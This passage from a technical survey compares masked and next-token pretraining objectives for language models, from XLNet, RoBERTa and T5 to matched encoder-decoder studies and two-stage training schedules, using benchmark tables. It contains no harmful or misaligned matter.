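$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_1}, \dots, x_{z_{t-1}})\right]$$

In ordinary next-token prediction, the order z is always 1, 2, 3 and so on. For "The early bird catches the worm", the order might instead be "worm", "The", "catches", "bird", "the", "early". The model then predicts "bird" from "The" on its left and "catches" and "worm" on its right. The words keep their original position numbers, and only the attention pattern changes. Over many orders, the model learns to predict each word using context from every other position.

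An ordinary Transformer can't do this. After "worm", "The" and "catches", its output would be the same whether the next position to fill was the second or the third. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each position two vectors. The content vector includes the word itself and is used for predictions later in the order. The model predicts the word from the query vector, which holds only the position and information from words earlier in the order. After pretraining, they dropped the query vectors and fine-tuned the network as an ordinary bidirectional one.

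Predicting every word in a random order made training slow to converge, so XLNet predicts only the last sixth or seventh of the words in each order. This is close to the 15% that BERT predicts, and it lets each prediction use most of the text on both sides of the word. XLNet is formally a next-token model, but in practice it resembles masking, except that it uses no placeholder and each hidden word can help predict the next one in the order.

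Yang and colleagues trained XLNet on BERT's data with BERT's settings and compared it with the best of three BERT variants. XLNet led by 1.1 points on MNLI (88.4 against 87.3) and 2.3 on SQuAD 2.0 (87.8 against 85.5). It also had a different architecture, Transformer-XL, which keeps vectors from the previous stretch of text and encodes relative positions. To measure how much this mattered, they trained a Transformer-XL with BERT's masking objective at the smaller size:

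| Model | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Masking on Transformer-XL | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| XLNet, predicting one token in seven | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.8 |

RACE is a reading test from English exams in China. On SQuAD 2.0, about two thirds of the gain came with the new architecture and one third with the new objective. On MNLI, the objective contributed more.

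### RoBERTa: the same objective, trained harder

A month after XLNet appeared, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) reported in *RoBERTa* that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They kept the architecture and masking but dropped next-sentence prediction, drew new masks each time a text came up, used larger batches and full-length texts, and trained longer on more data. The table shows the cumulative effect of these changes on models the size of the larger BERT. The number of sequences is the batch size times the number of training steps.

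| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| XLNet | 126 GB | 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |

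RoBERTa gained 3.6 points on MNLI over BERT without changing the masking objective. That is twice the advantage masking had over left-to-right training in BERT's own ablation. Most of the gain came before Liu and colleagues added any data. Their 16 GB run controlled for training data, as they say, but it processed about three times as many sequences as BERT. XLNet did slightly better than that run on SQuAD 2.0 with a third as many sequences, so this comparison doesn't show that masking had caught up with XLNet given the same amount of training.

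RoBERTa also shows that small choices can easily change the scores. Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of BERT, with the same masking scheme, scored 78.3 on SQuAD 2.0, up from 76.3 for the original. That gain is about as large as the one from XLNet's new objective. They also found that removing next-sentence prediction did not hurt performance, while Devlin and colleagues had reported that it clearly did. Liu and colleagues suspect that the original experiment removed the next-sentence loss term but kept the paired-passage input format.

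In a footnote, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that more tuning might also improve rival methods. Yang and colleagues tested this by retraining XLNet with RoBERTa's settings on their own larger collection of text. XLNet then led RoBERTa again, by 90.6 to 89.4 on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.8 to 90.2 on MNLI, though RoBERTa stayed ahead on RTE. By the end of 2019, masking and random-order prediction were within about a point of each other on most tasks. Neither paper trained an ordinary left-to-right model on the same budget.

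### T5 separates the objective from the attention pattern

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, which introduced T5 in October 2019, made the most systematic comparison of the period. T5 treats every task as turning input text into output text, so one network can handle classification, question answering and translation. The baseline was an encoder-decoder with about 220 million parameters, and every run processed about 34 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of BERT's total.

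The T5 researchers first compared objectives on this network. In prefix language modeling, the encoder reads the first part of a text and the decoder predicts the rest. In BERT-style masking, the encoder reads a corrupted copy of a text and the decoder rebuilds the whole original. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to the GLUE benchmark.

| Objective | GLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | SuperGLUE | English to German (BLEU) |
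|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix language modeling | 80.7 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 26.9 |
| BERT-style masking | 83.0 | 80.7 | 69.9 | 26.8 |
| Span corruption | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Restoring shuffled words | 73.2 | 67.6 | 58.5 | 26.1 |

Masking beat prefix language modeling by 2.3 points on GLUE and 4.6 on SuperGLUE, but the two scored about the same on translation, where the model has to write new text. Different forms of masking gave similar results. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of tokens gave GLUE scores within half a point of one another, and only 50% did clearly worse. Hiding runs that averaged three tokens added about a point on SQuAD. The researchers preferred span corruption largely because its short targets make training faster.

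They trained each architecture under both objectives, which gives separate estimates of the effects of attention and objective. The three architectures below need the same amount of computation, though the encoder-decoder has twice as many parameters.

| Architecture | GLUE, next-token | GLUE, span corruption | SQuAD, next-token | SQuAD, span corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention throughout | 73.8 | 74.7 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
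| Prefix language model | 79.7 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 78.9 |
| Encoder-decoder | 79.6 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 80.9 |

Allowing bidirectional attention over the input, which makes the causal model a prefix model, raised scores by 5.9 points on GLUE and 23.1 on SQuAD when both models were trained on next-token prediction. Training the prefix model on span corruption instead added about 2 points on each. In this experiment, attention over the input mattered more than the objective, especially for finding answers in a passage. The two next-token models also differ slightly in training, because the causal model predicts the whole text and the prefix model predicts only the part after a random split.

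The researchers concluded that masking always led to better results on later tasks than a language-modeling objective, but their table has exceptions. With causal attention throughout, for example, next-token prediction scored higher on SuperGLUE, 56.5 against 55.0. They also ran most settings only once, and the paper gives two GLUE scores, 79.6 and 80.7, for what it describes as the same prefix objective on the same network. Gaps of about a point are therefore weak evidence, but the 2- to 4-point advantage of masking in the encoder-decoder is stronger evidence. None of the networks was an encoder alone, as BERT is.

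### What the vectors themselves held

Fine-tuning changes a model's vectors, so fine-tuned scores don't show what pretraining put into them. Peters and colleagues examined ELMo's frozen layers instead. The lower layer was better suited to syntax, such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, and the upper layer to telling apart the senses of a word in context. Next-word training had therefore captured both grammar and meaning. Combining all layers worked better than using the top one alone, scoring 85.2 against 84.7 on SQuAD.

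Radford and colleagues also copied different numbers of GPT's pretrained layers into the model they then fine-tuned. Each additional layer helped, and copying all of them improved MNLI accuracy by up to 9 points. GPT could do some tasks before any fine-tuning. For example, to judge a review's sentiment, they added the word "very" to it and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. GPT's performance on such tasks improved steadily during pretraining.

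Devlin and colleagues froze BERT for named-entity recognition and trained a small LSTM on its vectors. The last layer alone scored 94.9, and the last four layers together scored 96.1, close to the 96.4 of full fine-tuning. ELMo scored 95.7 on the same data. On the separate test set, the fine-tuned smaller BERT scored 92.4 and ELMo 92.2. ELMo, a pair of next-word models reading in opposite directions, thus nearly matched a masked model on a task that needs a good vector for every word. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the training objective, since ELMo used LSTMs and a more elaborate tagger, while BERT used more of the surrounding document. None of these papers compared GPT and BERT on the same frozen-vector test, so the case for masking rested mainly on fine-tuned scores.

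### What the evidence could not separate

BERT's ablation kept data, model size and training steps the same but changed the objective and the attention pattern together. T5 varied the two separately, but only in models that had a decoder and were trained far less than RoBERTa. Nobody reported scores for a BERT-sized encoder pretrained on next-token prediction and then fine-tuned with bidirectional attention. That experiment would have shown how much of masking's lead such fine-tuning could eliminate.

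Training length was just as hard to rule out as an explanation. RoBERTa showed that BERT had been significantly undertrained, but Liu and colleagues did not train a left-to-right model on the same 160 GB of text for the same 500,000 steps. A next-token model learns from every position, so it might have needed less of the extra training, or it might have gained just as much. Researchers had good evidence that bidirectional models fine-tuned better at a given size and budget, but it took later experiments that matched data, size and architecture to test how much of that advantage came from masking itself.

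## Does masking still win when data, size and architecture are equal?

Masked models still win when researchers fine-tune them, but the size of the lead varies. Between 2022 and 2026, four research groups pretrained masked and next-token models of the same size on the same text. The masked models were better at sentence classification in all four studies and at finding answers in a passage in the two that tested it. Next-token models were better at predicting text. On MNLI, masked models of about a billion parameters led by 2 points in two of the studies and by 12 in another. Differences in fine-tuning probably explain most of that gap.

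In each study, the masked and next-token models processed the same number of tokens, so they used about the same amount of computation, but the next-token models made several times as many predictions.

### Six kinds of model on 100 billion tokens

At Meta AI, Artetxe and colleagues trained 24 models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Each processed 100 billion tokens of English books, news, stories and web pages. Three numbers define each model: how many tokens it hides, how many positions at the start of the text can all attend to one another, and how many positions at the end count towards the loss.

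Their method moves the hidden tokens to the end of the text, where they keep their original position numbers. If "early" and "worm" are the hidden words in "The early bird catches the worm", the network receives "The bird catches the", followed by placeholders for positions 2 and 6. With fully bidirectional attention, the move makes no difference because the network gets word order only from the position numbers. With causal attention, the move lets the placeholder for "early" use "bird catches the", which it otherwise couldn't use because those words come later.

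Different settings of the three numbers give six kinds of model:

| Variant | Attention | What counts towards the loss | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, causal | causal | every next token | GPT |
| Next-token, prefix | bidirectional over an opening stretch, then causal | next tokens after the opening | prefix language model |
| Masked, causal | causal | hidden tokens | none |
| Masked, bidirectional | bidirectional | hidden tokens | BERT, RoBERTa |
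| Mixed, causal | causal | next tokens and hidden tokens | CM3 |
| Mixed, prefix | bidirectional over an opening stretch, then causal | next tokens after the opening, and hidden tokens | none |

The masked and mixed models were trained with 15% of tokens hidden on average. Artetxe and colleagues trained two variants, "next-token, prefix" and "masked, causal", only at the two smallest sizes, and the other four at all five sizes.

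They then fine-tuned every model on six GLUE tasks. For each one they tried both causal and bidirectional attention and 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and kept the best score. These are the results at 6.7 billion parameters:

| Variant | Perplexity (lower is better) | Zero-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, causal | 11.4 | 69.0 | 88.6 |
| Mixed, causal | 12.0 | 67.8 | 88.8 |
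| Mixed, prefix | 12.9 | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| Masked, bidirectional | not applicable | not applicable | 91.0 |

The masked model led the next-token model by 2.4 points after fine-tuning. The lead was 0.8 points at 125 million parameters and between 2.1 and 2.4 at every larger size. Most of the lead came from two tasks with little training data, RTE (87.7 against 81.2) and MRPC (90.9 against 85.8). It was much smaller on MNLI (89.6 against 88.5) and sentiment (96.8 against 96.7). BERT's lead over GPT had also been largest on RTE.

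The smaller models help separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention pattern. At 355 million parameters, the ordinary next-token model scored 85.8. Masking with causal attention scored 85.2, next-token prediction with a bidirectional prefix scored 86.2, and masking with bidirectional attention scored 88.0. Nearly all of the gain came from combining the two changes. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained to predict words from the context on both sides to make good use of bidirectional attention.

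Next-token models were better at predicting text. The mixed causal model's perplexity was about 5% higher than the pure next-token model's at both the smallest and largest sizes, so added capacity did not remove the disadvantage of learning both tasks. Artetxe and colleagues also asked the 355-million-parameter models to predict the last fifth of each document from the rest. The prefix model, which uses bidirectional attention over the prefix and had trained on this kind of task, had a perplexity of 15.9, slightly worse than the ordinary next-token model's 15.7. They attribute this to the prefix model making fewer predictions during training.

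The zero-shot column averages six multiple-choice tests, such as picking the right ending for a story. The model scores each option token by token, which a purely masked model has not learned to do. The researchers could still compare the two directly on MNLI. They joined each pair of sentences with "right?" and a gap for "Yes", "No" or "Also". The masked model filled the gap, while the next-token model scored the text completed with each answer. At 6.7 billion parameters, the next-token model was right 55.3% of the time and the masked model 54.0%. At 2.7 billion, the masked model was ahead, 55.6% to 55.1%. Neither did well, since guessing among three answers gives about 33%.

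A next-token model can fill in a hidden word nearly as accurately as a masked model if it chooses from a short list of candidates. Artetxe and colleagues hid one word in each document and had a small masked model propose 32 candidates, which included the right word 95% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter next-token model scored the document with each candidate in place and picked the right word 78.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the masked model of the same size. This method requires running the next-token model 32 times per document instead of once.

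### Masked and next-token models at up to a billion parameters

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues presented their comparison at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained 15 of their 38 models in one run with one objective, and used the other 23 to test training in stages. The 15 included one next-token model and four masked models with different masking ratios at each of three sizes (210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters). All 15 processed the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in the same order.

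The researchers fine-tuned every model for at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, using bidirectional attention even for the next-token models. They tried six learning rates for each model and dataset, chose the best on held-out data, and averaged five runs. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter models, with 40% masking.

| Task | Dataset | Masked | Next-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | MNLI | 84.4 | 71.9 |
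| | QQP (duplicate questions) | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| | SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| | Average | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Entity tagging | Average of three datasets | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers | SQuAD | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 75.0 | 58.0 |
| | ReCoRD (news) | 56.0 | 4.9 |
| Search | MS MARCO | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| | NQ (Google questions) | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| | MLDR (long documents) | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| | Average | 80.0 | 78.7 |

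The masked model's lead was largest at finding answers in a passage. The next-token model scored 58.0 on SQuAD 2.0, where a model that always abstains scores about 50 because about half of the questions have no answer. On ReCoRD, the next-token model had learned almost nothing after 1,000 steps.

Masked and next-token models tied on entity tagging, though the next-token model was slightly ahead at 610 million parameters, 92.7 to 92.2. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name depends less on context from both sides. Another possible explanation is that their protocol let all the models use later words during fine-tuning, so the next-token model could recover context it had lacked in pretraining.

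The search scores are high because the researchers ranked only passages with human labels, not the full collection. The next-token model trailed mostly on long documents.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance in pretraining affects these scores. Comparing the masking ratios gives a rough idea of how much. At 1 billion parameters, the SQuAD 2.0 scores were 73.0 with 20% masking, 66.1 with 30%, 75.0 with 40% and 73.5 with 50%. The model with 30% masking also scored about 2 points below the 20% and 40% models on MNLI. They describe a U-shaped effect of the ratio for some tasks in larger models, but an unlucky run would explain this dip just as well. The 12.5-point gap on MNLI is far too large for such variation to explain.

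#### An early lead for next-token training

The next-token models learned faster at first, probably because they make a prediction at every position. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the 610-million-parameter models that they had saved during pretraining:

| Tokens processed | MNLI, masked | MNLI, next-token | SQuAD, masked | SQuAD, next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
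| 12 billion | 56.9 | 66.8 | 33.8 | 52.3 |
| 24 billion | 73.4 | 69.8 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| 47 billion | 79.4 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 66.7 |
| 94 billion | 81.8 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 69.4 |

The masked model had overtaken the next-token model on MNLI by the 24-billion-token mark and on SQuAD by the 47-billion-token mark, and it was still improving when the next-token model had nearly levelled off. It was also ahead in search by 47 billion tokens, but the next-token model kept a small lead in entity tagging to the end of training.

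Next-token models were also easier to fine-tune. Their scores varied less across random seeds and across learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001, which matters to anyone who can't try many settings.

### Ettin's matched pairs

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) introduced Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same training text, layers and training schedule, and differed only in their objective and attention pattern. Most of the models processed 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in the other two studies. The 1-billion-parameter models processed only about 667 billion because the researchers ran short of computing time. The encoders trained with 30% of tokens masked, and 15% in the last phase.

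A shared training recipe can favour one side without anyone noticing, so Weller and colleagues compared each model with public models of its own kind. Neither the largest encoder nor the largest decoder was weak for its type. The encoder averaged 91.6 on GLUE, against 90.7 for a DeBERTa encoder of similar size, and the decoder averaged 59.0 on ten zero-shot tests, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

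| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | MS MARCO, encoder | MS MARCO, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
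| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The encoders beat the decoders at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points on MNLI and 1.7 to 2.3 on MS MARCO. The 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder on both. Weller and colleagues tried 160 combinations of fine-tuning settings per model on GLUE and reported the best score for each task. Picking the best of many runs favors models whose scores vary more, so if masked models are less stable, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found, the results may slightly overstate the encoders' lead.

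The last two columns show averages over the ten zero-shot tests, where the decoders' lead grew from 1.3 points at the smallest size to 8.3 at the largest. To make an encoder produce text, the researchers put three placeholders at the end of the prompt, had the model fill the first, and repeated the process. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, the 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 29.3 and the encoder 7.6. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the decoder scored 62.9 and the encoder 52.3.

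Encoders did better on some zero-shot tests that resemble classification. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 35.6 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the decoder scored 33.6. On WinoGender, the model must identify which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and guessing scores 50%. The 1-billion-parameter encoder was right 68.2% of the time and the decoder 56.7%. This result suggests that masking can help even without fine-tuning when the model has to link words within a sentence.

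### A newer comparison in English and Japanese

*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, November 2026) reported on pairs of one encoder and one decoder, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters in each language. Both models in a pair had the same number of parameters outside the input vocabulary, the same tokenizer and the same training text, about 10 billion tokens for the smaller models and 20 billion for the larger. Their layers differed, because the encoder followed ModernBERT, from 2024, and the decoder followed Llama.

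Before any training on embeddings, Okada and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five kinds of task with its original attention pattern, so the decoders stayed causal. These are the scores at 1 billion parameters:

| Task | English, masked | English, next-token | Japanese, masked | Japanese, next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MNLI in English) | 82.1 | 75.4 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Finding answers (SQuAD in English) | 87.1 | 68.3 | 75.2 | 58.1 |
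| Sentence similarity | 84.0 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| Commonsense questions | 45.1 | 31.5 | 80.7 | 65.0 |
| Judging grammar | 49.3 | 22.3 | 8.1 | 11.0 |

The encoder won everywhere except on Japanese grammar, where both models did little better than chance. Its leads were much larger than in Ettin, perhaps partly because the models had so little pretraining.

Okada and colleagues then gave both models the same contrastive training with bidirectional attention and tested their text embeddings. The encoders again scored higher at both sizes in both languages, by 1.5 to 4.9 points on average. The researchers also tried Mistral's and Qwen2.5's layers in place of Llama's in the smaller English decoder. It trailed the encoder by 1.5 points with Llama's layers, 1.0 with Mistral's and 1.9 with Qwen2.5's. Since changing the decoder's layers moved the gap by up to 0.9 points, the difference in layers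 between the encoder and decoder may explain part of the encoder's lead.

Their results also cast doubt on whether next-token training always leads early in pretraining. They saved copies of the smaller English models during pretraining and gave each copy the same embedding training. The encoder was ahead by 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the first stage, 1.9 points halfway through, and 1.5 at the end. After about 10 billion tokens, their smaller English encoder scored 80.2 on MNLI, while the 610-million-parameter masked model of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored 56.9 after 12 billion. That model had made only 5,000 updates, because each update used 2.4 million tokens. The early lead of next-token training may therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the objective.

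### A lead of 12 points or 2

The four studies give very different answers for models of about the same size on the same task:

| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Next-token model's attention in fine-tuning | MNLI, masked | MNLI, next-token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | causal | 89.1 | 87.3 | 1.8 |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 billion | bidirectional | 84.4 | 71.9 | 12.5 |
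| Weller and colleagues | 1 billion | 667 billion | not stated | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |
| Okada and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | causal | 82.1 | 75.4 | 6.7 |

More pretraining probably doesn't explain why Ettin's gap is so much smaller than the gap of 12.5 points. Artetxe and colleagues found a gap of only 1.8 points with the same 100 billion tokens that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used. The MNLI score of Gisserot-Boukhlef's next-token model was also barely rising towards the end of pretraining, so extra tokens of the same kind would probably not have added 10 points.

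On MNLI, the two studies with 100 billion tokens differ much more in their next-token scores than in their masked ones. The masked model of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored 4.7 points below that of Artetxe and colleagues, while their next-token model scored 15.4 points below. It also did worse than their own smaller next-token models, which scored 74.6 at 210 million parameters and 75.5 at 610 million. Since the larger model still improved on other tasks, its drop suggests a problem with how it was adapted to MNLI.

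Fine-tuning length is one possible cause. A run of at most 1,000 steps with 32 examples each covers no more than about 32,000 sentence pairs, or 8% of MNLI's training set. Weller and colleagues made one to four full passes over the set, which takes between 12,000 and 98,000 steps depending on the batch size. Artetxe and colleagues used up to 124,000 steps for a task. Short fine-tuning lowers both models' scores, but it should hurt the next-token model more, because that model has a lot to relearn when it switches to bidirectional attention.

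### What it costs to change attention at fine-tuning

Artetxe and colleagues measured this directly by fine-tuning each model with both attention patterns. The scores are averages over the six GLUE tasks:

| Parameters | Next-token model, causal | Next-token model, switched to bidirectional | Masked model, bidirectional | Masked model, switched to causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 83.6 | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
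| 355 million | 85.8 | 77.1 | 88.0 | 81.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 87.2 | 79.0 | 89.6 | 81.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 88.7 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 88.6 | 80.3 | 91.0 | 82.6 |

Switching to bidirectional attention lowered the next-token model's score by about 8 points at every size. If the switch lowered the MNLI score by the same amount in the Gisserot-Boukhlef study, it would account for most of the 12.5-point gap. The remaining gap of more than 4 points would be over twice the gap in the Artetxe and Ettin studies.

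The objective seems to matter more here than the unfamiliar attention pattern. At 355 million parameters, Artetxe and colleagues also switched two other models to bidirectional attention after they had trained only with causal attention. The drop grew with the amount of next-token training, from 0.1 points for the masked model to 3.4 for the mixed model and 8.7 for the pure next-token model. One plausible reason is that a next-token model builds each vector to predict the following word, which is no longer a meaningful task once the vector can already include that word.

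Larger next-token models have made the same switch without any loss. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on GLUE. They also compared ways of turning the token vectors into one vector for the whole text:

| Fine-tuning setup | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attention, average of all token vectors | 84.5 | 87.5 |
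| Causal attention, last token's vector | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Bidirectional attention, best method | 89.4 | 90.9 |

Suganthan and colleagues found that bidirectional attention beat using a causal model's last token, which reflects the whole text, by 0.8 points at the smaller size and 0.5 at the larger. Their statement that it "dramatically improves performance" holds when the comparison is with averaging the causal model's vectors, because the vectors for early words reflect almost none of the text. With bidirectional attention, it made little difference whether they averaged the vectors or used the last token, so the averaging that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used is unlikely to have held back their next-token model.

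Neither paper explains why the switch lowered one set of models' scores by 8 points and left the other's unchanged. Gemma 2 is a newer design, and the training text and fine-tuning settings also differed. The Gisserot-Boukhlef models had a modern design like Gemma's but the same pretraining budget as Artetxe and colleagues' models, so either result could be the better guide to how the switch would affect them.

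Okada and colleagues' decoders kept causal attention and still trailed by 6.7 points on MNLI at 1 billion parameters and by 7.2 at 0.5 billion, so a large gap can appear without a switch in attention. Their models had much less pretraining, however, so the comparison doesn't rule out the switch as a cause of the 12.5-point gap.

On other tasks, switching to bidirectional attention probably helped the next-token models, because labelling names and locating answers often depend on later words. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (2023) found that the vectors of Meta's LLaMA did much worse at labelling tokens with causal attention, and therefore removed the causal restriction during fine-tuning. On SQuAD, the next-token model trailed the masked model by 9.4 points in the Gisserot-Boukhlef study, which used bidirectional attention, and by 18.9 in the Okada study, which did not. Similarly, in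 the BERT ablation, adding a two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right model recovered most of its SQuAD deficit.

The best type of attention for embeddings also seems to depend on earlier training. In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), a language model first learned to compress text into a few tokens, one after another, and then went through contrastive training. Causal attention worked better than bidirectional attention in the contrastive stage, but the compression stage had also used causal attention, so the setup favoured keeping it.

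A next-token model also takes time to adjust to bidirectional attention. Okada and colleagues measured the share of a converted decoder's attention that went to later words, which is 0 for a causal model and 0.5 if attention is spread evenly. For Sarashina2.2, a decoder pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens, the share was 0.39 after 100 steps of contrastive training and reached 0.62 only at step 3,000. If fine-tuning on MNLI is similar, 1,000 steps would stop the adjustment partway. But the embeddings had already improved sharply in the first 100 steps, so the model didn't need to finish adjusting to be useful.

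The evidence therefore suggests that masking leads by about 2 points on MNLI at this size when both models get at least 100 billion tokens of pretraining and thorough fine-tuning. The larger figure probably reflects short fine-tuning and the change of attention, though nobody has measured how much each contributed. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released their models, so others could measure this by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter next-token model on all of MNLI, once with each attention pattern.

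## Does it help to train with next-token prediction first and masking afterwards?

Training with next-token prediction first and masking afterwards can help by about a point on many tests, as long as masking makes up a large enough part of the training. Next-token models learn faster at first but masked models usually finish ahead, so several groups have tried switching from one objective to the other partway through. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a model trained this way beat one trained only with masking. Weller and colleagues found that a finished decoder still did not match its paired encoder after 50 billion tokens of masked training. The two studies gave masking very different shares of the training, which may explain most of the disagreement.

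### How a decoder learns to fill gaps

Causal and bidirectional attention use the same weights, so a network can switch from one to the other without changing its architecture. Engineers let each token attend to later ones, add a mask token to the vocabulary (or reuse a spare token), and train the network to predict hidden tokens.

One mismatch remains. In next-token training, the vector at each position predicts the following word. Ordinary masking uses the vector at the gap itself, so a converted decoder has to learn to make its predictions from a different place. Masked next-token prediction (MNTP) avoids this by predicting each hidden word from the vector one position earlier:

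$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MNTP}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid z_{i-1})$$

M is again the set of hidden positions, and z_{i−1} is the final vector at the position just before hidden position i, computed with bidirectional attention over the whole masked text. Suppose "catches" is hidden in "The early bird catches the worm". Ordinary masking predicts it from the vector at the placeholder, while MNTP predicts it from the vector at "bird", as a decoder would, except that this vector can also contain information from "the worm". If the first word is hidden, the model uses the vector at the start-of-text marker.

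*BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) credits MNTP to LLM2Vec, a 2024 method for turning decoders into text encoders. MNTP is still in use. *ShiftRAG* (2026) uses it as a brief warm-up before training a decoder to encode questions and documents. *dQwen3.5* (2026) keeps the same one-position shift when converting Alibaba's Qwen3.5 decoders into models that generate text by filling gaps.

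Researchers have tried four schedules for combining the objectives:

| Schedule | Starting point | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pretraining | random weights | next-token prediction, then masking, in one run |
| Continued pretraining | a finished decoder | masking |
| Detour | a finished encoder | next-token prediction, then a short return to masking |
| Alternation | random weights | a switch of objective every epoch |

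The schedules also differ in when the switch happens relative to changes in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Training usually holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it in a final decay phase. A two-stage run switches while the rate is still high, whereas a finished model has already been through decay.

### Two stages in one run

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested two-stage pretraining on their 610-million-parameter model with 40% masking. They split a fixed number of steps between next-token prediction and masking in five ways. The table shows average scores for each type of task after 42,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens.

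| Share of steps on next-token prediction | Classification | Entity tagging | Finding answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (masking only) | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% (next-token only) | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

The model that spent a quarter of its steps on next-token prediction scored highest in every column. It beat masking alone by 5 points at finding answers, but most of that lead comes from ReCoRD, where scores varied widely between fine-tuning runs. It led by 1.4 points on SQuAD and 1.7 on SQuAD 2.0.

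The two-stage model's lead is smaller against the best masked-only model. The masked-only row uses 40% masking, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained masked-only models of this size with other ratios. The best of these, with 20% masking, averaged 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on entity tagging and 65.0 on finding answers. The two-stage model beat it by 0.3 points on each of the first two and 2.8 on the third. Picking the best of four masked runs favours masking, while comparing with one middling run favours the two-stage model, so the true gain is probably somewhere in between.

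The researchers repeated the experiment with shorter training runs, which shows whether the benefit fades as training gets longer. On MNLI, using next-token prediction for the first quarter of training gained 1.2 points at 12,000 steps, 1.0 at 22,000 and 1.2 at 42,000. In search, it gained 5.0 points at 12,000 steps, lost 0.3 at 22,000 and gained 0.3 at 42,000. So in search, the next-token phase mainly gave the model a faster start, and longer masked training made up the difference. The gain on MNLI didn't shrink, at least up to 100 billion tokens.

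At 1 billion parameters, they tested only the 25% split and reported the same pattern. They also found that two-stage models were less sensitive to the masking ratio, but that test used masking for only the last 2,000 of 42,000 steps, so the ratio had little chance to affect the results.

### More masking for a finished decoder

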